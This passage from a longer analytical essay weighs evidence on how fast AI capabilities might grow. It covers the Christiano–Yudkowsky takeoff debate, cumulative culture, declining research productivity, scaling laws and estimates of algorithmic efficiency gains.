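Individual intelligence and learning from others may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems alone. We would expect this if selection for learning from others also improves individual learning, although two species can differ for many other reasons.

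Another reason for caution, from *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, is that modern children's remarkable capacity for absorbing knowledge may be a result of the human jump instead of its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are now more loyal and harmless than wolves, but it doesn't follow that the change happened because their ancestors were unusually loyal.

### Christiano's argument from selection

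Yudkowsky sees the rapid change from ape to human as evidence that AI could improve just as abruptly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejected this inference in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two debated it in a published discussion three years later.

Christiano argues that evolution favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced as chimpanzees, which had little to do with building technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Fairly simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but selection did not favour such changes, because passing knowledge on helps a whole group over many generations and does very little for the individual who does it. Once conditions changed and these skills became advantageous, evolution could improve them quickly.

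AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, they should adopt it when they find it, so unused improvements are less likely to build up. Usefulness should then rise steadily, even if abilities that nobody measures improve suddenly. Christiano has suggested that a mind no more intelligent than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, might beat humans at both.

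If he is right, the step from chimpanzee to human also overstates how much a better brain helps, because part of the gain came from turning an ape's brain to a new purpose. A second improvement of the same size would not repeat that part. Gradual change can still be fast, though, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, points out that Christiano still expects a much faster transition than people with any mainstream view do.

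### Whether developers would find every simple change

Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If the argument requires both claims and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of holding. A commenter made essentially this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden jump. Ngo replied that his post is a rebuttal of a rebuttal of one argument for fast progress, so it can't shift the overall conclusion very much.

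Another commenter thought the answer to the first question was obviously yes, since humans did evolve from apes. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. He considers three main explanations for why chimpanzees lack them:

- Advanced culture is not much use to a species without near-human general and social skills (40 per cent).
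- It would be useful, but selection did not favour it directly (45 per cent).
- It is too complex for such a species to acquire (15 per cent).

Only the second fits Christiano's account well. Under the other two, culture would have arrived abruptly even if evolution had been selecting for it all along, because other abilities had to come first.

For the first explanation, Ngo cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on copying errors. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected length of a chain of learners is 1/(1 − p). That is 10 learners at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 and 100 at 99, so a small improvement in learning can make a skill last much longer. Culture as a whole could still grow gradually, because learners would become accurate enough to preserve different skills at different times. Cracking nuts, for example, is easier to copy than building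 a boat.

The second question concerns AI developers, and Ngo's doubts about it seem well founded. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. If a good idea arrives late, more computing power may be available to exploit it, and the jump in capability will be larger. Developers also understand little of what happens inside a trained network. They may train a system on easily measured tasks and hope the skills carry over, in which case they are not selecting directly for what they want either.

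A later example supports him. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave a version of GPT-3. Its score on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Simple changes with large effects can therefore go unused for a while. But the jump was on one narrow kind of test, and others adopted the trick almost at once. Christiano would be wrong about overall usefulness only if developers missed something much larger, or missed it for much longer.

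One commenter argued that Ngo had misplaced the disagreement. In the commenter's view, progress depends on the quality designers select for, so even poor designers would make gradual progress if they kept judging systems by their usefulness. This is a fair reading of Christiano, but the argument works only if usefulness rises smoothly as designs improve, and Ngo's first and third explanations are reasons to doubt that it does.

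### A threshold that a species crosses once

Before language, most of what an individual learned died with that individual. Afterwards, discoveries could spread and accumulate. A species can acquire language only once, so if this change accounts for most of the human advantage, that advantage gives little reason to expect a similar gain from minds beyond ours.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely past the threshold for sustaining a technological civilisation. Evolution works gradually, so the first species to cross that threshold probably only just did so, and it built a civilisation before evolution had time to improve it much further. Speech is also slow and leaves out a great deal. A chess master, for example, cannot pass on the ability to see a good move at a glance by describing it.

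Suppose a million people each discover one useful thing in a lifetime. The table shows how much each person knows if everyone learns a given share of what the others discover.

| Share of others' discoveries learned | Things each person knows | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | – |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 10,000-fold |
| 10% | about 100,000 | 10-fold |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |

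The first 1 per cent of sharing multiplies knowledge by 10,000, and the other 99 per cent multiplies it by only another 100. The interpretation again depends on the choice of scale. Two-thirds of the gain comes from the first 1 per cent on a logarithmic scale, which fits the idea of a threshold that can't be crossed twice, but 99 per cent of the gain in the number of things known comes after that, which fits Yudkowsky's reply. On either scale, a hundredfold increase would matter a great deal if the extra knowledge were as useful as the first part, but it probably wouldn't be, because discoveries overlap and people already try to learn the most valuable ones.

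### AI systems that inherit and copy knowledge

A language model absorbs a large part of written human culture in pretraining, so AI has already had most of the benefit of inheriting it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope builds on this point by arguing that our ancestors learned far more in a lifetime than evolution could add to their genes, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Progress sped up sharply once culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI developers already carry data, code and methods from one model to the next, so there is no comparable loss for a new system to eliminate.

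If superior individual problem-solving was the main cause of human success, a better learning method could make an AI system much more capable with the same human knowledge, just as a human child becomes more capable than a chimpanzee raised in the same household. On Henrich's account, better individual reasoning would bring smaller gains, and progress would depend more on how many systems are working, how well they share results and how quickly they can test new ideas.

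AI systems differ from people most in how they share skills. A developer can copy a trained model exactly, whereas every human has to learn from the beginning. In Henrich's formula, perfect copying makes α zero, so even a small population never loses a skill. The average gain per generation is then β(0.577 + ln N), which is 7.5β for a thousand copies and 14.4β for a million. Having a thousand times as many copies less than doubles the gain, because each added copy is less likely to beat the best of the others. But a generation that takes a human population 25 years might take AI systems days, and that speed could make up for the small gain from adding copies.

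Copying one model's lesson is easier than combining many lessons. If a thousand copies of a model each learn something about a different problem, adding their parameter changes together could damage what each one learned. The copies can instead write up their results for one another, as people do, or the developer can train a new model on all their work, which requires more computing power. Easy copying may also reduce variety, which could be one reason Chen and colleagues' agents often converged on the same approach.

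Inherited knowledge also becomes harder to improve as it is refined. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* notes that once a society has highly refined its technology, an individual can rarely devise a car or a phone that works as well as existing ones, and blind copying often works better. An AI system that starts with everything people have written about machine learning has the same difficulty, because human researchers have already made the easiest improvements to find.

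## Research effort in the history of science and technology

If knowledge gets harder to improve as it is refined, science may need more and more researchers to keep advancing, and Chollet thinks it does. He considers science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI because its results become tools for further research, so he expects such an AI to face the same difficulty.

### Chollet's claim that science is linear

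According to figures in Chollet's 2012 essay, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thinks physicists learned no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. Computers were a million times faster in 2012 than in 1960, but in his view computer scientists knew only a few times as much. He concludes that progress is linear because exponential growth in resources only offsets exponential growth in difficulty.

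Exponentially growing effort would produce linear progress if each discovery took a constant multiple of the work behind the last. For example, if each discovery takes twice as much work as the one before, and the work a field does doubles every decade, the field makes one discovery a decade. But Chollet's simulation of a research field fits a square-root law better, with progress growing about 3.2-fold for every tenfold rise in effort. Exponentially growing effort would then produce exponential progress, until researchers had made most of the valuable discoveries.

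New fields such as computer science make new discoveries possible. Chollet applies the same model to these fields. He assumes that the number of possible fields is limited and that the most important ones come first, so exponentially growing effort again produces linear growth. He has no data on how many fields are possible.

### A survey of Nobel prizes

Chollet reasonably rejects counts of papers and patents as measures of progress because they mostly reflect how many people work in a field. In 2012 he relied instead on his own impression of progress. He later added a note saying that a 2018 Atlantic article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen provided the data.

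Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a survey in which researchers asked physicists, chemists and life scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their field was more important. Physicists, for example, might compare the Compton effect (1927 prize) with giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize). The researchers then calculated how likely a discovery from each decade was to win such a comparison. Chollet says in an interview (AI Podcast, *François Chollet*) that the graph of these results is flat in every field.

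If the average importance of Nobel-winning discoveries stayed flat over time, that would not show that progress was linear. The number of prizes hardly changes from year to year, so the average could stay the same even if scientists made ten times as many discoveries of prize-winning quality. The comparisons also only rank discoveries and don't measure how much more important one is than another.

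The graph stops at the end of the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's explanation that too few later discoveries had won prizes. They take this as a sign of decline, but prizes also come later than they used to. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of awards went to work from the previous 20 years. By 2015 the share was about half. Recent work may be less impressive, or the committees may have a longer queue of good candidates.

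### How economists measure research productivity

Technology is easier to measure than scientific understanding, because transistors and bushels of corn can be counted. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use this definition:

research productivity = growth rate of the output / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total research spending, including spending on equipment, divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. If a constant number of researchers could sustain steady exponential growth, research productivity would stay constant.

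The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows continuously at 35 per cent a year. Growth stayed near that rate from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of about 18. If 1,000 researchers had worked on chips in 1971, a doubling would have taken 2,000 researcher-years then and 36,000 in 2014.

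Bloom and colleagues kept the figure of "more than 18 times" when the American Economic Review published the paper in 2020. The figure depends on which spending they count. Their other estimates for the industry range from 8-fold, when they count only the part of each firm's research estimated from its semiconductor patents, to 26-fold on a broader definition.

Output in this example grew exponentially, so the finding is very different from Chollet's. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in 43 years, and each doubling required only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. The resources required therefore grew exponentially with the number of doublings, but returns measured in transistors increased enormously, since density rose about a million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold.

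The table shows how much research effort rose and research productivity fell in some of the other cases.

| Output | Period | Effort rose by a factor of | Productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (a rise) |
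| New drugs approved in the United States | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

For cancer and heart disease, research effort is measured by the number of publications about clinical trials. If all cancer publications are counted instead, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, but the gain from each published trial then dropped from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

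Research productivity fell for both corn and chips, but far more severely for corn. Corn yields only about doubled as seed research grew 23-fold, while chip density doubled about 21 times as chip research grew 18-fold. Knowing only that "ideas are getting harder to find" is therefore not enough to predict whether AI research will more closely resemble corn or chips.

Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at US companies, using measures such as sales growth. Research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of them, by about 10 per cent a year on average. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy calls these measures crude because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to innovation.

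He also reviews later estimates for other countries. The decline in Germany was similar to that in the United States, and the decline in China was much steeper. Results for Japanese manufacturing industries were mixed, with no statistically significant decline overall. In a 2020 master's thesis on machine learning, Tamay Besiroglu found that the number of researchers in computer vision had grown about tenfold, but progress on the field's benchmarks had not sped up.

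### Disputes over the estimates

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, argues that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises chip density by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. Bloom and colleagues also change the definition between cases. Life expectancy and crop yields both rose roughly linearly, but they measure the first in years gained and the second in percentage growth.

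Clancy illustrates the problem with measuring progress by growth rates using the example of a cook who invents one recipe a year. The number of recipes grows by 10 per cent a year when there are 10 and by 1 per cent when there are 100, although the cook is as inventive as ever. Clancy replies that the economic models being tested already allow for this, because they assume that researchers' tools improve as the economy grows, so the same number of people should add more each year. He also thinks people care about the rate of progress they are used to, and keeping that up requires more effort.

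The result for the whole economy is the least secure. Bloom and colleagues included it to find out whether new fields make up for slower progress in old ones, and Chollet's argument is also weak on this point. They measured output by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. This measure can't settle the question. In the United States it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although output per person had doubled.

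The decline in research productivity is much harder to explain away for chips. Guzey and colleagues start with the lowest estimate, an eightfold decline since 1971, and halve it because semiconductors now have many other uses. They then divide by four because the most talented people may have moved into software, and halve again because the firms have become older and more bureaucratic. With these adjustments, chip research comes out twice as productive as in 1971. Guzey and colleagues don't believe this result and present it only to show how much the estimate depends on such assumptions.

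The division by four is the weakest step because it relies on SMPY's comparisons within the top 1 per cent, which count how many people obtained patents or doctorates, not how many ideas each of them had. Bloom and colleagues also already adjust for some of the difference in talent, because less able researchers tend to earn less and so count for less. The last step would explain the decline but isn't evidence against it.

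Clancy calculates that corn research could have stayed as productive as before only if the share aimed at higher yields had fallen by 83 to 95 per cent as research shifted to other goals. He finds this implausible.

### Population and long-run growth

Economic output, for which there is a much longer record, did not grow linearly. MIRI's reply to Chollet points to world output, and Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* points to output per person over the past 500 years. Angus Maddison estimates that world output grew by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1000 to 1820 and 2.2 per cent a year from 1820 to 1998. Its doubling time fell from more than 300 years to about 32. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so output grew faster than exponentially over this period.

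The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. Everyone has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention, so technology should improve at a rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology led mainly to larger populations, not richer ones. This gives a simple rule:

growth rate of population = constant × population

Suppose a population of 200 million starts growing at 0.05 per cent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. It doubles after 1,000 years, again after another 500, and again after another 250. Kremer found that estimates of world population fit this pattern well until about the 1960s.

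He also compared regions that rising seas had isolated, including Tasmania. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their size. But these regions differed in more than population, and early population figures are partly guesswork.

This history counts against linear progress, at least in what people can produce, though Chollet could reply that he was talking about scientific understanding, not wealth. The history is consistent with his other claim, that progress needs growing inputs, because in Kremer's model the growing population is the input. With a constant population, the model produces ordinary exponential growth, and growth would be slower still if ideas became harder to find. Once richer families began having fewer children, higher output no longer led to faster population growth. By Maddison's estimates,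 growth in world output slowed from about 4.9 per cent a year in 1950–1973 to 3 per cent in 1973–1998.

### Large gains from few resources

A better method, such as the scientific method, could raise competence without a matching rise in resources. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six remedies on 12 sailors with scurvy, two sailors per remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered within days. The trial took about two weeks and settled a question that long experience at sea had not. But the Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice routinely until 1795.

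The research effort behind the Scientific Revolution as a whole is much harder to estimate. By the figures Chollet cites, there were about 16 times as many scientists in 1700 as in 1500. The scientists of 1700 also had telescopes, microscopes and air pumps, and could read one another's results in print. Better methods probably made each scientist more productive, but nobody can separate that gain from the effects of having more scientists and better equipment.

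Printing made copying far cheaper, but Europeans spent more on books in total. Jeremiah Dittmar estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that western Europe produced about 5 million manuscripts in the whole fifteenth century and more than 12 million printed books in its second half. That is more than five times as many books a year, at a third of the price. Printers also needed metal type, workshops, a large supply of paper, and many people who could read.

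The research group AI Impacts has searched more systematically for sudden technological jumps. Its 2020 catalogue includes ten cases in which a single advance equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Some of them required enormous resources. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship, and building it ruined its backers. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

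High-temperature superconductors are a better example of a cheap jump. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but until 1986 none was known to do so above 23 kelvin. Small teams working with ceramics raised the record to 93 kelvin by early 1987. They spent little compared with the Manhattan Project, though they drew on 75 years of earlier research. The record at normal pressure reached about 135 kelvin in 1993 and then hardly rose for decades, so the jump did not start a period of faster progress.

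### Kasparov versus the World

Kremer's model counts people regardless of ability. A 1999 chess game was a small test of whether more people can make up for lower ability. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth master advised it. On a typical move, about 5,000 people voted and the majority decided. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

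Yudkowsky infers that human minds combine very inefficiently. By his estimate, the voters' brains had about 10¹⁸ synapses in total, compared with 10¹⁴ in Kasparov's. He attributes the inefficiency to the limits of speech, since no player could transfer a finished analysis directly to a hundred others. The team still played far better than its best members would have alone, so the extra minds helped somewhat.

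In a footnote added later, Yudkowsky says that Kasparov had apparently been reading the opposing team's forum. He says this substantially weakens the evidence, because Kasparov could see his opponents' thinking without their seeing his. MIRI's 2017 reply to Chollet uses the game again without mentioning this.

Voting also wastes good ideas. Suppose each of 5,000 voters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the best move. The chance that at least one person sees it is 99.3 per cent, but on average only five people do, and they lose the vote unless they can persuade the others. Crivello gives a worse case, in which 1.2 million people jointly controlled a Pokémon video game and took 394 hours to finish it, compared with about 25 hours for one child.

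A large group should do much better than a small one when a good answer is easy to recognise, because only one person has to find it. For example, once someone finds a mathematical proof, other people can check it. But if nobody in the group has any chance of finding the answer, adding more people like them will not help.

### Why more researchers bring so little

Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that science has not sped up nearly as much as the number of scientists has grown, but they disagree about why, and the reason matters for AI.

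The simplest explanation for why progress has stayed constant despite more researchers is that problems have become harder. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1* reports evidence that inventors now need more training and specialisation, that research teams have grown, and that each researcher produces fewer patents. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that difficulty and the number of researchers would rise at just the pace needed to keep progress constant. A chip maker such as Intel can plan its hiring around a target, but scientific fields mostly take whatever funding they can get. Chollet answers in the interview that science works like a market. If researchers invest less, easier discoveries remain available, and someone else makes them.

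Another possibility is that each discovery builds on the last, so extra researchers can do little until the previous discovery is finished. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues consider a version in which effective research effort is the number of researchers raised to the power of 3/4. The 18-fold increase they measured in chip research then counts as about a 9-fold increase, so research productivity still falls a long way.

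Yudkowsky mostly blames institutions. He wonders why a start-up with ten people often seems as innovative as a corporation with ten thousand, and suggests that an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", and that everyone else sees those places are taken. He also suspects that universities know how to produce PhDs but not scientists. He admits that the sociology of science is not his field, and he offers no measurements.

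If a field stops adding researchers, progress should slow if problems are getting harder, but continue at nearly the same pace if the extra researchers were mostly waiting for earlier results or duplicating work. Cotton comes closest to a test, because research on it grew only 1.7-fold in 40 years, and Clancy notes long periods in which effort and yield growth both stayed roughly constant. This favours serial dependence or duplication as the explanation, though cotton breeders may have borrowed techniques from the much larger research effort on corn and soybeans. A few badly run institutions are unlikely to be the cause, because the declines occurred in several countries and at most US companies, but large organisations everywhere may have similar faults.

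An AI system would face harder problems just as people do, but its copies would not need years of training. If progress is limited mainly because each step depends on earlier ones, a million copies would help little unless each also worked faster, and they would still have to wait for experiments that take months. If human institutions are the main limit, AI systems that share information freely could achieve far more with the same amount of work than the history of science suggests.

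## Computing power and algorithms in AI progress

AI's own history is a closer guide than the history of science to the resources that further progress in AI would need. Most advances have needed several times more computing power than the ones before. But researchers have also kept finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less. Because computing power and algorithms improved at the same time, it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

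### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as resources grow.

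In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss fell roughly as training compute to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. For equal reductions in loss, the compute needed grows faster than exponentially. Going from a loss of 4 to 3 takes about 315 times as much compute, from 3 to 2 about 3,300 times, and from 2 to 1 about a million times.

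Later laws allow for the fact that no model can predict text perfectly. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The other letters are constants, and training takes about 6ND operations.

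Separating out E changes the arithmetic considerably. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put E at 1.9 and found that the rest of the loss fell as compute to the power −0.093, so halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much compute. With the exponent of −0.154 that they cite from Hoffmann's work, it takes only 90 times as much. If progress is measured in halvings, all of these requirements are exponential, but forecasts will differ greatly depending on whether each halving takes 90 times as much compute or a million times as much.

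### How a small fall in loss can matter

The average loss gives equal weight to every token, including the many that make no difference to a user. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. The probability the model assigns to the right answer then rises from 5 to 61 per cent, but the average loss falls by only 0.0025.

Small reductions in a model's error rate can greatly improve its performance on long tasks. A model that makes a fatal error in 2 per cent of steps completes a 100-step task 13 per cent of the time. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Small reductions in loss can also matter more than they appear to. If 1.9 of a total loss of 2.0 is unavoidable, a fall to 1.95 reduces the total by only 2.5 per cent but removes half of the avoidable loss.

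A model can lower its average loss by learning trivia, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily make it more useful. The loss curve alone is a poor predictor of usefulness. OpenAI's models may be an example, since their ECI scores rose by 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their text prediction reportedly hardly improved.

### Chess, Go, weather and proteins

Thorstad's claim that exponential increases in computing power bring only linear gains matches the main conclusion of Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected decades of records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power used. The last two columns of the table show the share of the variation in results that computing power accounts for, first assuming that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, then assuming that the relationship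 is a power law.

| Field | Data points | Gain from 10 times the compute | Logarithmic rule | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 80% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 63% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 92% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 88% |
| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 78% |

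The reason for the steep requirement is clear in some of these fields. If a chess player has ten possible moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height takes eight times as much computation. The average error of three-day forecasts in the United States fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, halving the error again would take more than 30,000 times as much computing power.

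The evidence for an exponential requirement is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An exponential rule and a power law fit about equally well in most of the fields, and a power law fits better in Go. The protein figure is based on five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues read reported the computing power used. And if chess performance is measured in odds of winning rather than Elo points, ten times the computing power improves it about fourfold.

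Algorithms also improved over the same decades, so a comparison of this kind attributes some of their effect to computing power. With unchanged programs, each tenfold increase in computing power would probably have added fewer than 242 points. Better programs also made much of the hardware unnecessary. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, but according to a test that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994.

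Progress that needs exponentially more computing power can also be worth the cost. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so each percentage point added to the drilling success rate saves a company like BP about $6.5 million per well. This is why oil companies have bought larger computers than the American weather service has.

### Training compute and the ECI

General AI capability, as measured by the ECI across many benchmarks, also rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm, or 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute and 4.5 points for every doubling. On this scale, steady gains in capability require exponentially growing training compute.

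Capability growth may not need exponentially growing resources when it is measured on METR's scale of task length. GPT-5 scored 24 ECI points more than GPT-4, which at that slope corresponds to about 40 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Between the two models, the time horizon grew about 61-fold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that the length of task AI can handle has grown roughly in proportion to effective compute. A customer who pays for hours of skilled work would see far weaker diminishing returns than the ECI implies.

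### What better algorithms save

If a new method reaches a given level of capability with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Some researchers measure this by training new models to match old ones. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. But developers rarely train models for this purpose, so most estimates are statistical. Researchers count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, much as economists calculate total factor productivity.

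The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. They then fitted Hoffmann's formula to these losses, but let each parameter and each token count for more every year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. If the value of a parameter doubles every 24 months and the value of a token every 12, compute efficiency doubles every 8 months.

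Ho and colleagues estimate the actual doubling time at 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to 3, though anything from 1.8 to 6.3 is consistent with the data. Over nine years, that range compounds to between about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They extrapolate to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but caution that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models. They also attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction to larger models and data sets rather than better algorithms.

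Newer estimates are meant to cover all of training, not just pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues quote two of them without error ranges: 3.5 times a year from Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and 10 times a year from Anson Ho (2026). As a simpler measure, they report that better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold since 2019.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
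|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at small scale, over about ten years | about 1.3 times |
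| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training | 3.5 times |
| Anson Ho | All of training | 10 times |

The highest figure is the hardest to check because AI companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so outsiders have to guess. If a company used three times as much compute as an analyst assumed, the analyst would mistake the difference for a threefold gain in algorithms.

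The ECI offers a rough cross-check. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, compute accounts for 10 of those points at a slope of 6.5, and a yearly doubling of algorithmic efficiency is enough to explain the other 4. But the slope is probably too high, because newer models had both more compute and better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, the slope would be about 5, and if it grew 10-fold, the slope would have to be below 4.

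Methods that save training compute can also increase spending elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that models gained as much from reasoning at length before answering as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, but these models are more expensive to run. Most of these estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better data, which companies now spend heavily on.

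### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations since 2012 and measured how much compute each one saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7-fold, but using all the innovations together saved only 7.9-fold, because some of their effects overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and for changes Gundlach's team had not tested still left the total under 100-fold.

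Much of the missing progress appears only in larger models. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then replaced them. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest training runs, gives a saving of about 350-fold. The better balance between model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 reduces the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7.

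Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance account for 88 per cent of it. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

This can make a single invention look like steady progress. Suppose nobody improves on a modern transformer, but developers keep training larger ones. The modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM widens with every increase in compute, so an analyst will record efficiency gains of about 63 per cent a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but none if it is an ordinary transformer.

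The size of the effect is uncertain. The 350-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters to runs of about 10²² operations, so a small error in the slope would change it considerably. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. But Ho and colleagues had already warned that recent innovations might bring little benefit to small models, and a direct experiment is better evidence on this than a regression.

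### A laboratory with fixed compute

Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI progress to speed up while outside inputs stay constant, so it matters how algorithms would improve in a lab that could not buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas. In the first, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 to 1,000 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000. In the second, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Capability again rises to 10,000 when A reaches 100, but further increases in A do not raise it.

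The second formula deliberately describes an extreme case, a laboratory that has discovered excellent methods for training runs too large for it to carry out. A leading laboratory would do better than the small-scale results imply, because its compute would stay fixed at a very high level and it could still use everything that works there. But it would lose the automatic gain that comes from applying known methods to ever larger models.

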